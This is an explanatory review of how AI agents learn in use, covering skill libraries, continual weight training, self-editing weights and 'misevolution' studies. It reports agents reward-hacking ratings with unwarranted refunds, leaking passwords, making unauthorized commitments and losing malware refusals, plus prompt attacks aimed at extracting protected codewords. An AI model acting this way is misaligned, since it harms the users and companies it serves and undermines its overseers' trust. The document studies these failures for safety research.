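Weaker models had more trouble maintaining a skill library. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills across the five fields, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. An AI grader gave GPT-4o's skills an average quality score of 5.68, compared with 7.94 for GPT-5.3-Codex's. GPT-4o tended to save a separate skill for each narrow case, such as filtering trading data by date. One of GPT-5.3-Codex's skills covered a whole class of errors in reading financial tables, with checks on units, totals and the order of years.

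However, stronger models didn't always gain more. GPT-5.3-Codex improved by 0.098 on average, GPT-4o by 0.077 and Opus 4.7 by 0.058, although Opus had the best scores when starting afresh. A model needs some basic competence before this works. The researchers stopped a trial of a small open model, Qwen3-32B, after 32 tasks because more than half of its commands were failing.

### Keeping a library useful

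As a library grows, the agent has more chances to choose the wrong skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on SkillsBench tasks. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and dropped again when the researchers added irrelevant skills, even though the right ones were available in both cases. In another condition, agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. The original benchmark gave each task only its own small set, and agents rarely had trouble finding a skill.

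Real agents also miss instructions that would help them. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied rules that people had added to real skills, such as a command to run before finishing. The rules helped four agents only about half as much when the agents had to decide whether to open the skill as when the harness loaded it for them. Loading every skill automatically isn't a good solution, because opening just one increased the text an agent processed by 50% on average.

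An agent can also benefit less from having more skills. In SkillsBench, human-written skills raised scores by 18 or 19 percentage points on tasks that came with one to three of them, and by 10 points on tasks with four or more. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the number of skills may not explain the gap, but overlapping skills can conflict. A bank's agent might have one skill that requires offering a free card before closing an account and another that requires closing it at once. Correcting the first would leave the second in place. Ge and colleagues designed SkillMorph to edit several skills together for this reason. Other systems check whether a new skill can be merged into an existing one before adding it, which keeps the library smaller but carries the same risk as merging notes.

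A skill that works in one setting can fail in another. The same human-written skills raised Opus 4.7's success by 18 percentage points in Claude Code but by only 11 in OpenHands, a different harness. They also lowered average success on 13 of the 87 tasks. In a task about adaptive cruise control, the skill steered agents towards a complicated optimisation method when a simpler one would have worked. Li and colleagues propose that every skill should state its expected cost, the situations it suits and a simpler method to fall back on. A team should also retest its skills whenever it changes the model or the harness, since a skill that made up for an old model's weakness may only slow down a new one.

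## Updating the weights of an agent in use: continual learning as a service

An agent has to open a note or a skill before following it, and it often fails to do so. A lesson in the weights affects every answer without retrieval. Cursor trains such lessons into one model for all its users and needs billions of tokens of live use for each update. *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service" (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), aims to train them into the model of a single agent with a few hundred examples. Developers keep their own harness and change one line of code so that the agent sends its requests to a server whose model learns from them.

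### From a conversation to new weights

The prototype runs Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on one chip and trains it on another. Both chips work at the same time:

1. The server answers the agent's requests and saves each prompt and response.
2. A verifier, here a short program, checks the response against the agent's rules and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The example then goes into a replay buffer, a temporary store with room for 512.
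3. Once the buffer holds 32 examples, the training software picks 32 at random and uses them to adjust an adapter.
4. The server loads the new adapter without stopping, so later responses come from the changed model.
5. An example leaves the buffer after a fixed number of updates, or sooner if the buffer is full and it is the oldest.

A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds and a test conversation takes 30 to 60, so the weights can change several times during one test conversation. The published algorithm has no gate, so every update goes straight into use.

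The replay buffer makes up for the shortage of data. A live agent gets only one attempt at each request, so CLaaS trains on that attempt several times. If the buffer holds 160 examples, each has a one-in-five chance of being in any batch, so over 50 updates the model trains on each example about ten times.

### What an adapter changes

Fallah and colleagues leave Qwen3-8B's own weights fixed and train a low-rank adapter, usually known as LoRA. A neural network keeps most of its weights in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A full update can change every entry:

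4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers

A rank-16 adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns:

W′ = W + BA

(4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 numbers

That is 1/128 of the full update, or about 0.8%, but the adapter is less flexible than a full update. A reduces the input to 16 numbers and B expands them back to 4,096, so the adapter can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions. That may be enough for a new habit but not for a new profession. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but would be an impractical way to turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. CLaaS uses rank 32, which doubles the count to 262,144 for a matrix of this size.

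Because W never changes, a developer can get the original model back exactly by unloading the adapter. The model can still forget while the adapter is loaded, since BA affects its response to every input, including those unrelated to the lesson. But an adapter can change the model less than full training can, and Fallah and colleagues cite earlier research which found that adapters learn less and also forget less.

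### Training on old examples

Cursor's live training requires on-policy data, but CLaaS reuses older data and corrects for its age. For each response y to a conversation x, the software compares how likely the response is now with how likely it was when the server recorded it:

ρ = π(y | x, θ) / π(y | x, θ_old)

Here θ stands for the adapter weights in training and θ_old for the weights that produced the response. The training then tries to raise the following quantity, added up over all the responses in the batch:

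min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the response was than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and two of the three methods in the paper set ε to 0.2. If a response has an advantage of 1, the quantity rises with ρ as training makes the response more likely. It stops rising when ρ reaches 1.2, and the example has no further effect. A bad response likewise has no further effect once it has become 20% less likely. This keeps the model from changing too much in response to a handful of examples that it sees ten times each.

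The three methods compute the advantage differently. REINFORCE++ compares each reward with the average. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses the difference between the predicted and actual reward. SDPO, the most successful of the three, uses self-distillation.

### Self-distillation

Distillation usually means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are versions of the same model, and the teacher does better only because it has received the feedback.

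Suppose a user has talked an agent into revealing a secret codeword. The teacher receives the same conversation, plus a message that the answer broke the rules, that the user was attacking, and that the system instructions take priority. This hint makes the teacher assign a higher probability to a refusal. Training then moves the student, which doesn't receive the hint, towards the teacher's probabilities. If the student had resisted the attack, the teacher would have received the student's answer as an example to repeat. Cursor used much the same idea in simulated training, inserting hints after Composer's bad tool calls.

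CLaaS measures the gap between the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the student's probability for each possible next word, Q is the teacher's, and M is the average of the two, then:

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

For example, if the only options are "Sure" and "Sorry", the student might give them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the teacher 20% and 80%. The divergence is then 0.193. It falls to 0.024 once training has moved the student to 40% and 60%, and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A reward of 0 would have shown only that the whole answer failed. The teacher supplies a correction at every word, which is probably why the method needs so few examples.

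Self-distillation should also limit forgetting. The teacher's weights are a running average that moves 1% of the way towards the student's at each update, so a short run of unusual customers can't change the training target much. When the feedback is irrelevant, the teacher and student already produce nearly the same outputs, so the update changes little. But the method is vulnerable to wrong feedback, because the teacher follows a wrong hint too, and training then puts the mistake into the weights as readily as it would a correction.

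### A hundred attacks

Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on scenarios from the IH-Challenge benchmark. In each, the agent's system prompt contains several rules, such as never to reveal a codeword, to write in formal English and to refuse requests for code. Another AI model plays a user who tries to make the agent break any one of the rules. The attacker gets up to three attempts and is told after each whether it worked.

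The untrained model withstood 54.3% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt and 27.2% when it had three. The paper describes the attacker as adaptive, which would mean the task keeps changing, but the extra attempts alone could explain the drop. A defender that withstands a single attempt 54.3% of the time would withstand three independent attempts only 16% of the time.

The researchers drew 100 scenarios and split them into five groups of 20. The agent worked through the groups in order, and after each one the researchers saved a checkpoint and tested it on all five. They compared the three training methods with a frozen model that learned through its context. This model's system prompt contained a log of earlier attacks, verdicts and feedback. When the log exceeded 20,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest entries.

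| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Forgetting (percentage points) | Success of the last checkpoint on all groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Log in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The first column is a fairer test than the last, which the paper highlights, because by the last column the model had trained on all 100 scenarios. Self-distillation scores three times as high as the log in the last column. In the first, after at most 300 graded responses and usually far fewer, it had already more than doubled the success rate on scenarios the model had never seen. The results are averages over nine runs, and the gap is far larger than the variation between runs.

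Replay made much of the difference. Self-distillation ended at 45.3% when the software discarded examples after a single update, 68.4% when it kept them for 25 updates, and 75.2% when it kept them for 50. REINFORCE++ also improved when examples were kept for up to 25 updates, but its training collapsed at 50. A learning rate that was too high could ruin the model within one or two groups. Fallah and colleagues found good settings by trial and error on the same task. A live service can't tune its settings this way beforehand, so without a gate to block bad updates, its customers would be the first to encounter a collapsed model.

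The frozen model finished slightly worse with the log than without it. The researchers argue that a defender has to obey every rule at once, while an attacker needs only one gap, so examples of old attacks don't help much with a new combination of rules. That may be right, but the log was also a poor use of text. It filled the prompt with thousands of words of hostile messages and left an 8-billion-weight model to draw its own conclusions. Nobody condensed it into a rule such as "no user message can change these instructions". The paper also describes tuning settings only for the training methods.

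### How much the model forgot

The researchers measured forgetting by subtracting each scenario group's final score from its best score at any checkpoint since the model trained on that group. Averaged over the first four groups, the drop was 4.2 points with self-distillation and 8.9 with the log.

The measure can't fall below zero, so random variation alone makes it positive. A model that never changes might pass 5, 6, 4, 5 and 4 of a group's 20 scenarios at the five checkpoints. Its best score would be 30% and its last 20%, so it would appear to have forgotten 10 percentage points. Some of the forgetting in the table, and perhaps most of the forgetting in the log, could be noise of this kind. The evidence that self-distillation halves forgetting is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it learns well.

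Catastrophic forgetting also usually means losing abilities other than the one being trained, but the experiment tested the model only on earlier scenarios of the same kind. It didn't test whether the model still wrote code or did arithmetic as well as before, or still refused dangerous requests. Every user in the training data was an attacker, and the feedback labeled them as one each time. A model could do well on this benchmark by treating everyone as an attacker, and the paper reports no test with harmless users.

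Most deployments also lack a verifier. Each scenario came with a program that could determine exactly whether the agent had broken a rule. A customer service agent has no such program, and Fallah and colleagues hope to use signals from the environment and AI judges instead, though these are much noisier.

### One adapter for each customer

CLaaS trained one adapter for one stream of conversations. A company could instead keep a separate adapter for each customer, so that one customer's private conversations never affect another's answers. It could also delete or reset one customer's adapter without changing the others.

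Storing an adapter for each customer is the easy part, because adapters are small. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and each adapter is 1% of that size. A thousand customers would need 160 gigabytes of adapters plus one shared model, compared with 16,000 gigabytes for a thousand full copies.

The bigger saving is in running the model. A chip works efficiently only when it uses the same weights to answer many requests at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its hardware fully. A person with their own full set of weights would send one request at a time, which might be a hundred times less efficient. Only large organisations could afford that. With adapters, the server can pass everyone's requests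 through the shared W together and then add each customer's own BA, which is a small calculation.

Each adapter also needs its own data and tests, and it works only with the model it was trained on. When the developer moves to a new base model, the service has to retrain every customer's adapter, so it must have kept the training data.

### Learning without a reward

Test-time training doesn't need a verifier. Before the model answers, the software adjusts some of its weights on the incoming material, for example by having the model predict parts of a document. Transformer describes two designs from Google that take this further. Titans puts a small memory module beside a frozen core model. The module updates its own weights when the input doesn't match what it predicted. Because the core is frozen, it can't forget what it has learned, but the module still has limited capacity. Nested Learning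 instead gives a network fast-changing layers that take in new information at once and slow-changing layers that protect what the model already knows.

HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but its largest version had 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. The benchmarks didn't test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings.

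A more unusual method is to let a model edit its own weights directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment from November in which researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and elsewhere gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace for writing code. The model could try out an edit up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it. In the main set of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4 points, and the third made no significant difference. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

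The option to withdraw a harmful edit is a partial safeguard, but the model can detect only the harm it tests for, and the tests were all maths. Each session also began from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could make a hundred such edits in a row without losing something. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

### What the leading laboratories do

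As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google continuously updates the weights of a general-purpose model from live use. The closest documented cases are Cursor's models, which are specialized for coding, and OpenAI's router, which only chooses which model answers.

Anthropic has said it is working on the problem. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. Transformer reported that his colleague Sholto Douglas had already predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, Anthropic's public offering for agents that learn from experience is dreaming, which rewrites text rather than the model's weights. Any of these companies could be running a model that
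 updates its weights in use internally, but that is speculation, as are most accounts of what would follow.

One of the better-argued predictions, from Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, is that laboratories will come under pressure to release their strongest models earlier if models learn mainly from deployment. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. Under those conditions, Anthropic would have lost four months of learning, and a rival with a slightly worse model could overtake it by releasing that model sooner.

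Start-ups are moving faster, mostly with open models. Trajectory raised $45 million for a platform that collects feedback from a customer's applications and automatically retrains an open model on it, according to Inc. Russia. Harvey, the legal AI company whose agents had improved with dreaming, uses the platform to train models on the finer points of contract analysis. Engram's founders say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want to put a whole team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model has the kind of company knowledge a long-serving employee has. Neither account includes measurements of forgetting.

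### The case for text

Letta, a company that makes memory software for agents, has argued since 2025 that agents should store what they learn as text. Letta points out that a text memory is easy to read and undo, and can move with the agent to a new model, even one from another company. An agent that has learned in one model's weights loses what it learned when its owner switches models.

CLaaS partly answers two further objections from Letta. The first is that training the weights usually reduces each experience to a single number, while a written note can use everything in the feedback. Self-distillation also uses the wording of the feedback. The second is that models are too large for a developer to save a copy after every update, which is true of full weights but not of adapters. The argument about portability still holds, and more strongly the more often new models come out.

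By June 2026 Letta was more critical of the text that agents write. It reported that memories lose detail and become generic after repeated rewriting, or stay too specific to use elsewhere, and that they don't reliably change what an agent does. Letta proposes training a separate "memory model" to write the notes, with a reward that depends on how well the agent performs on later tasks. This also means training weights, but ahead of time and in the model that writes the notes. Letta also expects developers to eventually move some notes into the agent's own weights to save space in the context. The company sells memory software, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its account of the weaknesses matches what Zhang and colleagues found when models kept revising their own lessons.

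### The case for weights

Patel thinks notes can never be enough, and makes the case with an analogy that Dwarkesh Podcast published in August 2026. A student who has never touched a saxophone tries to play it, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes and tries to play. Patel argues that no matter how many students do this, no set of notes will let the last one play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

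The saxophone analogy is less persuasive for language models, because they aren't beginners at most of what people ask of them. A model can already write code that uses UTC and only needs to know that this team wants it. Notes work well for lessons like that, but less well when a job depends on hundreds of small judgements that affect one another, because models cope badly with that much interrelated detail in their context. Some learning therefore probably requires changing the weights. But careless weight updates damage what a model can already do, which helps explain why the large companies have held back.

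Researchers disagree about how serious that damage is. Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026), in *Panini*, call learning in weights "promising, but delicate" and built a structured text memory instead. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who is now building agents that learn continuously, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Learning in weights and learning in context may also help each other. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, tested whether a model that first infers its task from context can then make more targeted changes to its weights.

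### Where Patel and Amodei stand now

In June 2025 Patel published an essay subtitled "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck" on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. That August, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed.

Patel has since become far more optimistic about AI, but not about models' current ability to learn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest, sooner than previously forecast. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. The two positions are compatible if AI researchers soon build AI that can solve this problem.

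Amodei doubts that the problem needs solving. In the February interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that ordinary training and learning in context might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He argued that a million tokens of context is days or weeks of human reading, and that longer contexts are a matter of engineering. Speaking to the columnist Ross Douthat the same month, he raised the possibility that leaving out continual learning could make AI safer. Patel has set out the same case fairly in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If an employee takes six months to become productive, perhaps a model could hold those six months in its context.

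### A test that could settle it

An example from the February interview shows where Patel and Amodei disagree. Patel employs video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei replied that a capable model could do the job after looking through the old interviews and the history of edits and asking the staff some questions. Patel thinks something would be missing, which can be tested.

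Researchers could take one base model and six months of edits, each with the feedback it received, and build four editors. The first would have the whole history in its context, or as much as fits. The second would have notes that a good memory system had condensed and corrected. The third would train an adapter and keep no notes, and the fourth would train an adapter and keep notes. Every editor would get the same experience in the same order, the same computing budget and the same effort spent tuning settings. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents broadly enough to cover all four, since an update may change the harness, the weights or both.

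CLaaS comes closest to such a comparison among weight-training systems, but it left out condensed notes, the strongest version of the text-based approach. Researchers would also have to test each editor on new videos to measure what it had learned, and on a fixed set of unrelated tasks, including requests it ought to refuse, to measure what it had lost. Finally, they should replace the base model with a newer one. The notes would carry over immediately, but the adapter would need retraining, and the results should include that cost.

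If Patel is right, the adapter's lead over the notes should grow with each month of experience. If Amodei is right, the editor with the full history should keep up with the adapter as long as that history fits in context. If condensed notes did as well as the adapter for all six months, the remaining argument for updating the weights would be cost, because the model has to reread its notes for every video, while an adapter takes up no context.

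## Loss of safety through ordinary learning: the misevolution experiments

An agent that learns in use can become less cautious as it gains skill. Shao and colleagues call this misevolution, meaning harmful change that comes from an agent's own learning, without an attacker. Their September 2025 paper was the first systematic study of the problem. It used models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as smaller open models, and covered changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

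The agents in these experiments got better at their tasks as they learned. A coding agent that kept notes solved 60% of a set of 50 software problems, up from 46%. An agent that practised using desktop programs raised its success rate in one code editor from 13% to 40.5%. Both agents also became less safe, but a check of task performance alone would have passed both changes.

### Self-training

One of the systems, Absolute Zero, trains a model without outside data. The model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and earns a reward when a Python program confirms its answer. Shao and colleagues compared four of the resulting models with the originals, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion weights. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Before self-training, the two models that specialised in code refused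 about 32% of requests to write malware. Afterwards, they refused 0.6% and 5%.

The models' safety declined gradually over 200 steps of self-training, with tests every ten steps. The training problems were ordinary, harmless coding tasks. The researchers also had the original 7-billion-weight coding model imitate the correct solutions from self-training, without any rewards. The share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 63.5% after self-training with rewards and to 52.3% after imitation, so harmless examples can weaken a model's safety under either method. Shao and colleagues suspect that pressure to get better at a task overwrites safety training, which other research has found to be shallow. The comparison fits that idea but can't confirm it, because both methods applied that pressure.

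The desktop agent, SEAgent, chose its own practice tasks and made them harder as it improved. After this self-training, its rate of unsafe actions across 140 test cases rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The original agent refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, but the trained agent did it, which is a real loss of caution. In another example from the paper, both agents attempted a task on a phishing website. The original agent clicked on the text box and then failed to finish, while the trained agent got further and pressed the dangerous button. Some of the measured rise in unsafe actions may therefore come from greater skill rather than less caution.

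### Notes that weaken refusals

The largest drop in refusals came from notes alone, with no change to the model's weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then put those notes in its context and gave it 160 requests for malware. The agent refused 87 of them (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%) without the notes. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% of requests to 20.6% (33 requests).

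The notes may not have caused all of the loss of safety. Before learning, the agent's instructions were a single sentence telling it that it was a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, they also told it to use its strategies and memories to complete the current task. That addition could make a model more compliant by itself, and the paper doesn't report a test that combined it with unrelated notes. Other results in the paper suggest that the set-up matters. Before learning anything, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 46.3% of the malware requests in one experiment and 36.3% in another. With memory, its refusals fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, a much bigger change than the ten-point difference between the experiments.

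The researchers also gave agents 30 tasks that depended on broken tools. Two models invented results more often when they had memories of earlier tasks, but only by three cases each, which could easily be chance.

### How one refund became a rule

The clearest example of misevolution is a simulated customer service agent that learned to hand out refunds. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the agent for 100 rounds. Each round went as follows:

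1. The customer described a problem or asked about a policy in one sentence, without requesting a refund.
2. The agent saw the possible actions, such as giving an explanation, an exchange or a refund. It also saw how often each action had succeeded and some examples of past successes and failures.
3. The agent chose an action and replied.
4. An AI evaluator gave the reply a score and a comment, which went into the agent's memory.

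Every ten rounds, Shao and colleagues tested the agent on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds earn high ratings and began to issue them regardless of what the customer asked.

One event could have this effect if the agent picks the action with the best record. Suppose explanations had earned a high rating in 30 of 50 rounds, a success rate of 60%, and the agent's only refund had also earned one, a success rate of 100%. The agent gives the next customer a refund too, and that customer is also pleased. Refunds keep adding to their record, while the agent stops giving explanations and so never finds out whether they would have worked. Training on thousands of examples would dilute the influence of one refund,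 but an agent with a memory store can read about it before every decision.

Waiting for more cases before trusting a success rate would only delay the problem, because refunds really do please customers. The agent measures customers' ratings but not what the refunds cost the company. This is reward hacking, like Composer's needless questions, except that it happens without any change to the agent's weights. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that memory can become unsafe without an attacker, in which an agent summarises a successful strategy and leaves out the conditions that made it safe. For example, after rightly refunding a customer for a broken product, an agent might record only that "refunds satisfy customers" and omit that the product was broken.

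The evidence from this simulation is thin. It tracks one agent and uses ten test requests, so each request moves the result by ten percentage points. The evaluator instructions printed for this experiment in the paper's appendix also belong to a different scenario, in which a customer gives a high score only to a salesperson who lies about a drone. Either the paper printed the wrong instructions, and readers can't check how the evaluator rated refunds, or the evaluator did use them, and its ratings rewarded lying.

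For their main results, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They created 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tested seven models. In one case, the memory listed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and a 2% rate for explaining policy. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order, citing those figures.

Without memories, none of the models behaved unsafely. With them, the average rate of unsafe behavior was 71.8%. Rates varied widely between models. In one of the three runs, an AI judge marked 39 of 40 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro as unsafe and 14 of 40 from GPT-5. Human judges agreed with the AI judge on nearly every case. In one case, Gemini told a person who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe deeply, because its memory contained low ratings from people who had gone to hospital over false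 alarms. When asked a similar question, Claude Sonnet 4 explained why the ratings didn't apply to a gunshot wound and told the user to call an ambulance.

This larger experiment shows that models will follow a misleading memory, but not that an agent would acquire one through ordinary work. Gong and colleagues similarly warn that a single unsafe act doesn't show that a system has drifted from one update to the next.

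### Tools and workflows

To test the tools that agents write, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk. For example, one agent wrote a tool that checked whether a web address belonged to a company by looking at how the address ended, so it accepted "malicious_example.com" as part of "example.com". The agent later used this tool to decide which addresses to trust.

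Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. For instance, one agent had a tool that found names and phone numbers in customer records. It reused the tool to anonymize medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient.

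The 65.5% doesn't measure a decline in safety, though, because the researchers didn't give the second task to agents without a saved tool. Those agents might have written the same insecure code from scratch. The experiment shows that agents write flawed tools and don't recheck them, but not how much reuse adds to the risk.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to order an agent's steps. The first workflow had a single step, in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of changes to improve coding performance, the best workflow had the model make three separate attempts and choose among them. The refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

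Nothing in this workflow looks dangerous, but arithmetic could explain most of the fall. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the model prefers any answer to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 4.8%

That is close to the measured 5.6%. The three attempts probably resembled one another more than this calculation assumes, so the choice among them must matter too. In one case, two attempts at a spam-sending program only simulated contact with the attacker's server. The model chose the third, which actually contacted the server, because it matched the request best.

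### Partial remedies

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each of three parts, and none brought safety back to its original level.

| What changed | Measure of safety | Before learning | After learning | With remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B base model) | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
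| Workflow (AFlow) | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

A short round of extra training on 1,000 examples of safe answers recovered most of the safety lost through changes to the model's weights, though that loss was small. But someone has to supply the examples and repeat the training as the model keeps learning.

As a fix for memory, the team told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and to make its own decision in the current context. They also added warnings suited to the task, such as a reminder about safety when writing code. The share of successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and the refusal rate regained 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost. In the experiment with hand-written memories, the average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction is very easy to add, and the coding agent still solved 60% of its software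 problems. But the instruction doesn't correct the memories themselves, so the customer service agent would still see a 99.5% success rate next to "refund".

For the workflow, a sentence telling the model not to choose harmful answers made a small difference. If refusals disappear because the system tries three times, stopping whenever any attempt ends in a refusal might work better. The team didn't test this, and it would block more harmless requests. For tools, they proposed scanning each new tool for security flaws and having a second model check it again before reuse, but didn't test either step.

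### Is memory really the cause?

An agent with memory may become less safe over time for reasons other than its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran email assistants through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, between January 2000 and August 2001. Violations, such as leaking private information or making commitments without authority, accumulated for an agent with memory and for one without, so memory alone can't explain the increase. The running total could only rise, but the emails also became more numerous and more sensitive as Enron approached collapse.

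To separate the two causes, the researchers kept the test messages fixed and changed only the memory:

1. They replayed the first part of a stream of messages so that the agent built up a memory.
2. They made a read-only copy of that memory.
3. They gave the agent 40 test messages with this copy, without saving anything from the test.
4. They gave the same messages to the same model without memory.
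5. They repeated the process with a longer part of the stream, adding 200 messages at a time.

They counted a violation against memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from a note the agent had retrieved. The rate of such violations is:

q(ℓ) = (1/40) Σ U(x, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the number of past messages used to build the memory, and the sum runs over the 40 test messages x. U is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so ten violations give a rate of 0.25. The test messages stay the same, so a steady rise in q can't come from a change in the tasks.

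Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. The rate usually rose as memory grew, but it varied widely by design. On the invented streams, designs that kept old messages and searched them broadly reached about 0.3 to 0.5, while one that kept only recent messages mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates were lower on the Enron emails, roughly 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

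Designs that retrieved summaries also tended to do worse. In one example, an agent summarised two emails that promised severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Neither email supported that promise, which came from combining the two. An assistant that consolidates its notes could make the same mistake even if every note was correct.

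Rates still rose with the amount of memory when the team shuffled the past messages into random order, although one design that stores notes in a tree did much better after shuffling. In the refund simulation, however, one event appeared to set off the collapse. The two results are compatible because the failures differ. As other people's records accumulate, an agent has more chances to retrieve the wrong one, whereas a rule about refunds takes effect as soon as the agent adopts it.

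### How much to trust the rates

The figures for office assistants are too high to take literally. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used harder test messages, selected because at least one design had failed on them in a trial. Randomly chosen messages showed the same upward trend, but at lower rates. The AI judge also flagged too many violations. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of answers and confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory.

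The researchers argue that such errors raise every rate equally and so can't create an upward trend, but their own figures cast doubt on this. Among answers that the annotator considered safe, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of those written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. If false alarms are more common when an agent has a memory, they might also become more common as the memory grows. A breakdown of the judge's errors by memory length would show whether they do.

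The annotator's own labels still support the main finding. They marked 83 of the 855 answers as unsafe without memory and 177 with it.

A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on a user's computer and keep their notes in plain text files. The researchers hid unique strings in password files, gave each agent 20 routine developer tasks and searched its output for the strings, so they didn't need a judge. In one task, an agent exposed the passwords when it followed a note it had saved earlier on how to run a health check.

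The team then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about other work. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent ever flagged the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse fastest and Claude Opus 4.6 slowest. GPT-5.4 ended with violations in two of the 20 tasks on OpenClaw and six on SecLaw, so the platform mattered as well as the model.

It isn't clear why harmless notes had this effect. They may have made handling passwords seem routine, or the extra text may have distracted the model from its safety instructions. Adding the same amount of text about an unrelated subject would help distinguish these explanations.

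Together the experiments are good evidence that memory can cause unsafe behaviour without an attacker. They measured leaks and mistaken commitments, not refusals of harmful requests, so they don't confirm everything in the earlier study. SE-Agent's 45-point drop in refusals has not yet been tested with a comparison this careful.

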